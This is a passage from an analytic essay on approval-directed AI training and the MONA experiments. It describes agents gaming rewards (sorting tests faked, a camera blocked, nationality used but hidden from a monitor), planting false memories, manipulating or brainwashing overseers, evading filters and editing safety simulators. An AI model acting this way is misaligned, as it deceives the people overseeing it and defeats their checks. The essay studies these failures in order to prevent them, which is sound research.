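That is better, but not very reassuring. Since p depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, a belief that it will corrupt Hugh could be self-fulfilling. Christiano put more weight on another protection, which defines the rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action *instead of* Arthur taking it. With that definition, p is 0 in this example, so HACK scores 0 and the alternative scores 0.6.

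The definition doesn't help if asking Hugh to rate an action distorts his judgment. He has to look at a description of the action to rate it, and in *Abstract approval-direction* Christiano concedes that a system trained on human ratings may produce actions "optimized so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. In the worst case, as one commenter described it, a system puts a simulated Hugh in a box with a dial for his approval, shows him every possible sequence of actions, and carries out the one he likes best. The system would then choose a sequence whose description brainwashes him.

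Christiano replied that this follows only if Arthur searches over whole sequences. Forty yes-or-no choices make about a trillion sequences, and one of those may well be a text that breaks Hugh's judgment. If Hugh instead rates each choice as it comes up, he sees two options at a time, eighty in all, and a single yes or no has very little room for a hypnotic argument. But the smaller the action, the harder it is for Hugh to see its purpose, as with Arthur's foot. Christiano also pointed out that the brainwashing sequence does harm when someone describes it to Hugh, but not necessarily when Arthur carries it out. This is somewhat reassuring, though less so if the real Hugh reads the description.

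Christiano's other reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions. He granted that this isn't enough, since even a stupid process that searches for long enough will run into Carey's problem of actions that Hugh misjudges. An overseer who stays smarter than the proposer and also keeps the search short is in a much better position than one who does only one of these.

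AI assistants are supposed to keep the operator ahead of the system she is judging. If a proposal deceives her, a rival system can point out the deception and she can change her mind. But if the proposal threatens her, or takes over her computer and makes it register approval before she has consulted anyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake. Christiano once recommended having a slightly less intelligent program filter everything before she saw it. He had dropped the idea by the time of *Concrete approval-directed agents*, because the smarter systems might find ways to communicate with the filter, and he remarked on Arbital that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come."

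## Does planning power bring the agent's own goals back?

A machine that predicts a good planner needs some ability to plan, and Christiano hopes that it will use this ability only to serve the planner. This could fail in several ways. Training may produce goals in a part of the system that was meant to have none. Arthur may need goals of its own to work out what Hugh would approve of. Hugh's ratings may reward the same behaviour as an ordinary objective would, and the plans he rates highly may be dangerous in themselves.

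### A memory that plans ahead

Programs don't usually start pursuing goals by accident, but in *Optimization and goals*, Christiano explains how an approval-directed program might if its designers train it by gradient descent. This is the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps toward a higher score.

His design has two learned functions. The action function A reads the agent's current memory s and picks an action a. The memory function S combines the old memory with a new observation x to produce the next memory. At each step t:

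- a_t = A(s_t)
- s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)

The designers let an early version control a robot. They record its observations and their approval, r_t(a), of each possible action a at each step t. They then adjust A and S to maximize the sum of r_t(a_t) over all steps.

A can't make plans, because it only matches each memory to the action with the most approval. S has to choose what to keep, because the memory is too small to hold everything. If S chose only for the next round, it would throw away whatever wasn't immediately useful, so a good S has to predict what the agent will need later. If the robot sees a puzzle on a sheet of paper, S may work out the answer over many steps and store it. If S predicts that the robot will come across a fact again, it may not store it. Managing memory this way makes the agent better at its work, but it is also planning for long-run approval.

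During training, these plans can't change anything because the observations are a fixed recording. After deployment, the memory affects the action, and the action affects what happens next. Christiano imagines S storing a false memory of the user asking the agent to write down X. A then writes down X, and the note is there whenever X is useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing the note unasked loses 1 point of approval in each of three rounds, and that having it gains 1 point on each of ten later occasions. A would not write the note if the memory were accurate, but S gains 7 points overall by storing a false one. In a more extreme version, which Christiano calls facetious, S stores a false order to build another AI whose goal is to maximize the first AI's future reward.

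S gets no practice at this during training. On a fixed recording, a false memory that leads A to a less approved action only loses points. The example therefore works only if S has learned a general habit of choosing memories for their expected payoff and applies it in a new situation. Christiano expects simple rules of thumb to turn into such a habit with enough training data. That is plausible for a very capable S, but he doesn't know whether goal-directed behaviour would appear before or after human-level performance. He is wary of designs that are safe only while the system is good enough but not "too good".

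He considers four responses, and none satisfies him:

- Designers could assume that every intelligent system has goals. He thinks it is too early to give up on the alternative.
- They could train S only on how useful a memory is at the very next step, and hope that what it learns also works over longer periods. He considers this too optimistic.
- They could have S store whatever the overseer would most approve of storing. Engineers would then have to work out how the system should organize its knowledge, which may be a serious problem, though perhaps a manageable one.
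- They could wait until the problem appears. He finds this tempting, but wants to get further with theory first.

The example also shows a limit of myopic training, in which each action is reinforced only by the feedback given to that action. This works for A, but the value of a memory depends on what happens later, so S needs some credit for later results.

### Planning in order to predict

To predict Hugh's rating, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and it might choose them because they serve the goal of predicting accurately. In his 2014 essay, Christiano proposes making these internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. If Hugh is coherent, steps that he rates highly lead to overall behaviour that he approves of, just as steps that maximize X lead to behaviour that maximizes X.

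Christiano thinks internal approval-direction could even be an improvement. An agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find one that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand it. An internally approval-directed agent wouldn't look for such mistakes, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for them. One reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors from actions to steps of reasoning, which he can also misjudge. He can misjudge steps, but many separate misjudgments would have to combine to produce a plan he would reject.

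Hugh's approval can't guide every step. Arthur has to move data between registers to work out whether Hugh would approve of something, so it can't first work out whether he would approve of moving the data. Christiano replies that goal-directed agents have the same problem. A chess program moves each number because that is the next instruction, not because it has concluded that doing so will help it win. Arthur can likewise follow fixed instructions and rules of thumb that people chose because they lead to actions Hugh would approve of.

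In *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, Christiano describes two principles for organizing the inside of such an agent. Under the first, the system makes every internal decision to maximize V(a), where a is the action it finally takes. V(a) is how good the operator would consider that action on reflection. Under the second, each internal decision i has its own function V_i, which ranks the options for that decision. He prefers separate functions where designers can build them. But he notes that backpropagation, which calculates how each part of a network should change to improve the final score, is already a crude way of deriving V_i from V. If it is too crude, the system may in effect follow the first principle.

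A system that internally maximizes V(a) looks a lot like a goal-directed agent. Christiano isn't very worried, because a flawed planning method can't easily lead to a harmful action if harmful actions score badly. The flaw would have to cause irreversible trouble while the agent was still choosing a single action. His one candidate is extortion, which he doesn't take very seriously. Someone might run many copies of the agent's memory manager in settings that reward forgetting, and so pressure the real one into forgetting a critical fact.

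This is a good answer for a component that pursues V clumsily, but not for one that training has aimed at something else. In a separate discussion that Christiano joined, another researcher described a system that plans very well but is only mediocre at inferring people's goals. It might predict their plans correctly during training and later produce a competent plan for the wrong objective. Christiano accepted most of a related argument, that a good predictor of human thought probably contains something consequentialist, and that its builders may not understand this part if a brute-force search produced it. He did not accept that researchers therefore need a theory of rational planning before they can build a safe predictor.

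Christiano has also changed his mind about whether this kind of search can produce approval-directed agents. In the 2014 essay he doubted it, because a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and selects them for intelligent behaviour gives designers little control over how the agents use their intelligence. In a later note he withdrew this conclusion and said that people could probably build approval-directed agents from powerful black-box search or gradient descent. He made it a priority to handle this case or understand exactly what prevents it. The note doesn't include a method for building such agents.

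### When approval equals long-run value

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training, even if it works as intended, may reward the same behaviour as the methods it was meant to replace. He compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later.

Let Q\*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. If the overseer's approval M(s, a) equals Q\*(s, a), the most approved action is also the best action under ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent has two berries. It can eat them for a reward of 2 and get nothing afterwards, or plant them for no reward now and a harvest worth 10 at the next step. Q\* is then 2 for eating and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for planting. An overseer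 who immediately gives the two actions these ratings teaches the agent to plant, just as the delayed harvest would.

Ngo also shows that the conversion works in the other direction. Any approval function M is the optimal long-run value for the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For planting, this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is the reward the agent originally got for planting.

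To choose well, the agent has to estimate that planting will get a 9, and it may do so by working out what the berries will grow into. Ngo concludes that myopic training doesn't have to produce myopic thinking. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agreed but still thought myopic training was useful.

Shah replied that somebody has to forecast the long-run effects of an action, because nobody can wait a hundred years before giving feedback on it. He would rather have a human do this, perhaps with AI help, because people can't yet trust the agent to select what they consider good. He also thinks human approval fails more safely than a reward function, because a small error in approval probably won't make a catastrophe score well, as a small error in a reward function can. His example is a boat-racing program that went around in circles because this scored well, although a person judging its actions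 would not have approved.

Ngo was not persuaded. He argued that if the overseer approves of whatever he expects to produce more berries, the agent will learn to gain power that helps it get berries. Shah answered that the overseer would object once he saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo thought that someone assigning rewards could penalize this just as well. They concluded that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its results. Shah thinks people often do this. Most reject killing one person to give his organs to five others, and Shah doubts that they calculate the outcomes first. Ngo expects the overseer of a very capable agent to rely on forecasts, which are hard to make. He estimates that training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to its level would have taken years or decades longer if people had first needed to understand the advantages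 of each move.

The equivalence is correct, but I think it proves less than Ngo wants it to. One commenter noted that it holds even for an overseer who gives random ratings. The agent's behaviour is then optimal for some reward function, but nobody would expect an agent that acts at random to seek power. Whether an agent seeks power depends on how the overseer arrives at his ratings. If Hugh refuses to approve of theft, some reward function matches his ratings, but a designer could hardly write it down without knowing what Hugh refuses. Ngo's argument is stronger when Hugh approves of a plan he doesn't understand because he expects good results.

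AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's reply concerns imitation, which is closer to the machine in Christiano's short text. He pointed out that an imitator's training score depends on how closely its output matches what the overseer would have done. The consequences of that output don't affect the score, so a manipulative action doesn't score higher for succeeding. The imitator can still do well at long tasks if the overseer it copies does well at them.

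Ngo asked why training would favour a system that tries to act as the overseer would in pursuit of X over one that just pursues X. Hubinger had noted, in reply to Abram Demski, that an imitator, unlike a system pursuing the goal directly, also copies odd habits that don't help with the goal. Training on enough such habits might therefore favour the imitator. But Shah reported that he, Ngo and Demski all doubted that myopic training was likely to produce the kind of thinking Hubinger wanted. The difference matters if the traveller to Oxford changes her mind, because an imitator cancels the taxi, while a system that has learned to pursue her arrival might not.

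### Danger in the plans

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that writes plans for people to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. He argued that if it selects for people pressing "approve", it is already searching for a way to bring about an outcome. If it somehow avoids this, it still produces plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He concluded that planning is consequentialist whatever system does it.

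Yudkowsky described a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind but whose outputs always lead to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search can find that fact without wanting anything. Ngo suggested that a system that plans only for hypothetical situations isn't trying to achieve anything in the real one. Yudkowsky granted that this might make the system somewhat safer, but he located the danger in "the structure of planning". Someone could give the system its real situation as the next hypothetical, and it would be dangerous without any internal change.

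Unlike Arthur, the time machine selects only for paperclips. Hugh can reject a plan even if it would produce many paperclips, and he will reject one that kills the programmers if he understands it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most worrying for plans that Hugh can't understand but is tempted to approve because plans of that kind tend to work.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects developers to give in to a similar temptation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI could in practice found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, only by consequentialism (searching for actions that lead to outcomes it wants) or by imitating skilled humans. Imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless by default, but he argues that it can't take an AI far beyond human data.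 He concludes that developers who want to go further will have to use consequentialism, and he expects ruthlessness to come with it unless somebody invents a way to prevent this.

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To develop new science and technology there, they need a way to decide which ideas to keep. He expects their errors to accumulate if they keep whatever seems right. If they instead keep what works, consequences increasingly shape their thinking, and the influence of the original human examples fades.

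A commenter objected that humans in the box could also learn from what works, and that their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. The commenter asked why an AI couldn't imitate that whole process. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learned, at least not well enough to learn a completely different topic missing from its training data.

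Since Byrnes wrote this in early 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that no human had proved, so it is now hard to maintain that language models stay close to what people have already done. His broader argument survives because developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, and he allows that models could go beyond human data by becoming more consequentialist. The proofs also do not show that such systems must be ruthless. Yudkowsky told Ngo that developers might plausibly achieve superhuman theorem-proving without building a dangerous agent.

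A separate worry is that an agent may learn to care about the distant future even if its training doesn't reward this. Byrnes raises it in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), in a footnote to his discussion of the training proposal MONA. He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit what the AI can do, but the footnote adds that a setup that seems to produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones. Shah replied in the comments that this concern supports saying that the problem might happen, not that the approach is doomed. Byrnes agreed, and edited the post to make clearer that the point was secondary. Shah also argued that an agent should want to seek power only if this pays off within the period that its rewards cover. Byrnes answered that people can plan much further ahead than their experience of reward goes back, and gave the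 example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan.

### When the user gathers resources

The perfect imitator in Christiano's thought experiment has no goals of its own, but it could still be dangerous because it can give its user much more power to pursue her goals. Money and influence help with almost any goal, so a consequentialist user will often tell the machine to acquire them. Ngo makes a similar point about overseers, who will approve of actions that gain power if they expect the power to lead to results they value.

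Suppose a landlord would buy every underpriced flat in her city if she had the time. She can view only a few a week, so her ambition has done little harm. A machine that does what she would tell it to do could make offers on all of them in one morning. It would be predicting her instructions correctly, and the harm to tenants and other buyers would come from her own goal, no longer limited by her time. Predicting her more accurately wouldn't prevent this harm, so other people have to be able to restrain her, just as they would if she had hired a thousand agents.

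The danger to the landlord herself depends on what the system does when she wants to stop. If she decides to sell the flats, a faithful imitator sells them, because that is what she would tell it to do. A system that had learned to want the flats might resist, and she could not have foreseen this from its purchases, because the imitator would have bought exactly the same flats.

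## What happens when agents are trained on approval instead of outcomes?

Christiano's essays on approval contain no experiments, but a Google DeepMind team published some in January 2025. Their paper, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), cites his 2014 essay as having a similar conceptual target. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended myopic training against Ngo. The team tested whether an agent still learns to cheat over several steps if the only feedback on each step is the step's immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

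### Leaving out the future

A chatbot that flatters a user in a single reply is hacking its reward in one step. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that increase the reward only when combined, such as covering a camera and then doing what the camera is there to prevent. These hacks are harder to catch because the first action may look harmless and may spoil the evaluation of the second.

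MONA removes the reward for setting them up. Let s_i be the situation at step i, a_i the agent's action, r the reward and γ the discount on later rewards:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose a_i to maximize r(s_i, a_i) + γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …
- MONA: choose a_i to maximize r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the non-myopic approval. The second rule is Christiano's approval rule with an immediate reward added. Later steps count only as far as the overseer foresees them, and the approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences.

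The team also proved a result about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it would let the agent score higher. Ordinary training gives the agent this incentive over every later situation and reward, while MONA limits it to the current situation, reward and approval. An agent trained with MONA may know how to set up a future cheat, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. It can still gain by misleading the approver about the current action. The proof relies on a diagram of what influences what during training, so it applies only to systems that the diagram describes correctly.

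### Three tasks that reward cheating

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the first model's tests it passed.

The test grade counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that varied tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and that the program then earns 0.6 on the varied tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the varied tests lead to a total reward of 0.7 and the trivial tests to 1.1, so training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for either set is 0.1, so the agent has no reason to switch to the trivial tests.

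The team ran each method ten times with different random seeds. The ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

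The approval in this task contained very little foresight because the grader ignored coverage. The result is therefore good evidence for the short-sighted half of MONA but weaker evidence for the far-sighted half. It also depends on the model being inclined to try cheating. In early versions of the task the model rarely tried, and both methods produced honest programmers.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. Cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always predicted it. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

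Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored more. The team then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which shows that their decisions depended on nationality, while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. A monitor checked the summaries for mentions of nationality and found almost none from either method. In one run the team accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalizing them, and the results hardly changed, so the ordinary agent didn't need the monitor's penalty to learn to hide its use of nationality. The team suspects that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

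Camera Dropbox, the third experiment, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the designers expect one box per episode. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Suppose, for illustration, that pushing in one box takes 10 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 25. The honest agent would earn 0.90, and the agent that blocks the camera would earn 1.75.

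Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When MONA training started with an agent that already cheated every time, the agent unlearned the cheating about as quickly as it learned the task from scratch. Without approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task at all. It also needed a longer planning horizon to do well when the approval included random noise, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without cheating at some horizons.

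The approval in this task came from a policy that the team had computed using the correct reward. This tests the mechanism fairly, but it assumes an overseer who already knows the right answer. The team also built an auction task in which it expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so the task couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

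### When the approver watches the outcome

The most important result for Christiano's argument comes from a variation on the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a separate frozen model used it to decide on the loan, and the score of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still learned from one step at a time and gained nothing from its own later decisions. But reward hacking returned, as the agent's summaries soon led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

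Short-sighted training is therefore not enough. If an overseer rates an action by observing its consequences instead of forecasting them, the agent learns to do whatever gets high ratings, including things she would reject if she understood them. More accurate information about results can make her a worse overseer, because it lets her reward plans she doesn't understand.

*MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, from the safest to the least safe:

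1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves an action if it would help her do so.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. She asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting score.
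5. She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result.
6. She lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates the approval exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

The last option recreates ordinary training. The first is very restrictive, since the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. The team expects the second to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. The third can go wrong even though nobody observes an outcome. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, correctly expect a high score, and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders liked it.

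The DeepMind team left it to others to measure how safety changes along this list. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, began measuring this in March 2026. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the data DeepMind had released for Camera Dropbox and found that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what its designers intended in 7.7%. With perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not rerun this comparison, so these figures confirm what the released data contain but are not an independent replication.

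Heath then replaced the perfect approver with a learned one made from two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the cheat, and the agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's runs, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The learned approver didn't teach the task in that time, so the experiment can't show whether a competent agent with the same approver would be safe.

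### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming task, the agent could read its tests and write a program that just returns the expected answer for each. Designers have to make each step small enough to judge accurately, which may mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

Removing an incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour disappears. An agent may unintentionally take a step that sets up a later cheat because the step also looks useful now. *MONA* also acknowledges that a model with a stable character of its own might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded.

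Training on approval also limits an agent's ability. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer forecasting its value would probably have rated it low, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Learning the move was safe because the reward in Go is simply winning. When the reward is imperfect, a strange move that scores well could also be a hack, like the pricing code that Hugh couldn't follow.

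Approval training limits an agent less than pure imitation does, however. If the approval accurately forecasts how well an expert would do after each possible action, a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it takes the action with the best forecast at every step, while an imitator also copies the expert's mistakes. With perfect forecasts of the best possible play, MONA finds the best possible policy. These results show that the quality of the forecasts, not short-sighted training as such, limits how well an approval-trained agent can do. But they concern measured reward, and an expert's forecasts are unlikely to be that accurate in unfamiliar situations.

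### Why outcome objectives may fail

The agents in these experiments were weak, and their cheating was harmless. Marklund and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect worse from very capable agents with outcome-based objectives. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely.

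They define a catastrophe as an expected result below some threshold between two baselines: the best result from acting without any information about the world or the designer's preferences, and the result of skilfully maximizing an arbitrary objective. Their main theorem assumes that:

- the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world, and it scores only outcomes
- the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximizes this objective
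- the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome
- which outcomes the agent can reach reveals nothing about which are good.

Under these conditions, an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least D / p bits of information about the designer's preferences. D is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The probability p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is tiny, the agent cannot bring about most safe outcomes, so the designer must specify a very large number of alternatives.

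In the simplest version, every outcome is either good or bad. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is good, the agent can reach one in a billion, and anything below a 50% chance of a good result counts as a catastrophe. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective must contain about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far too much to write by hand but small compared with the data developers use to train language models.

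Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger figure. They say that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. But picking out a safe outcome can take much less information than describing one in full. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

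The independence assumption also matters, because it prevents the agent from learning about one outcome from another. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share the same value, and the requirement can stay just as large if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. But the agent still can't learn about one cluster from another, and real preferences are more connected, since somebody who objects to a blackout will usually object to a flood too.

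The theorems don't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as approval based on an overseer's forecast. This is a reason to study such objectives, but it doesn't prove they are safe. An overseer can approve a harmful action by mistake. If she rates actions by their observed results, as in the modified loan task, outcomes determine the reward again. A system may also learn to pursue outcomes even if its training judged only actions. Marklund and colleagues leave open the related question of when a system that has stopped learning is safe to deploy.

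They also think that much of the promise of superintelligence depends on outcome-based objectives, because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. If the agent is trained on approval, somebody has to recognize that each step toward the cure is good. Their alternative is to keep an outcome objective but limit how hard the agent optimizes it. They prove that if the limit is sufficient, even a poor objective can produce better results than uninformed action. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to its original behaviour.

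### How developers train agents now

There seems to be no public description of a deployed agent trained on approval alone. Ordinary chatbot training comes fairly close when people rate single replies. But according to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), the standard way to turn a language model into an agent for long tasks is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests.

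In 2025, the DeepMind team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems' hacks did limited damage and developers could usually detect and fix them. That advice is now dated. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite reward hacking in recent frontier models and hacks that caused real-world incidents. They also warn that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects may teach the model hacks that the monitor misses.

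One common training stage resembles training on approval. Developers train several expert models, then have a student model attempt tasks while the experts score each token (piece of text) it writes. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the score is the logarithm of the expert's probability for that token divided by the student's, kept within fixed limits. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the expert gives it 0.1 instead, the score is about −1.10. Each score applies only to its own token, so the student gets no credit for what the token leads to later.

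This method is short-sighted in the same way as MONA, but the expert's score reflects what the expert would have written, so the student is closer to Christiano's imitation learner than to an agent that seeks approval. The experts have often learned from outcomes, though. The two experts in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one for long tasks and one for alignment, go through reinforcement learning before developers combine them. If an expert has learned a hack that way, the student can copy it without receiving a reward for the result.

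*Cowork-Gym* (2026), which builds simulated workplaces for training agents, includes a version closer to Christiano's idea, in which the student learns from a teacher trained only to imitate selected examples. In another version, the teacher has also had reinforcement learning on outcomes.
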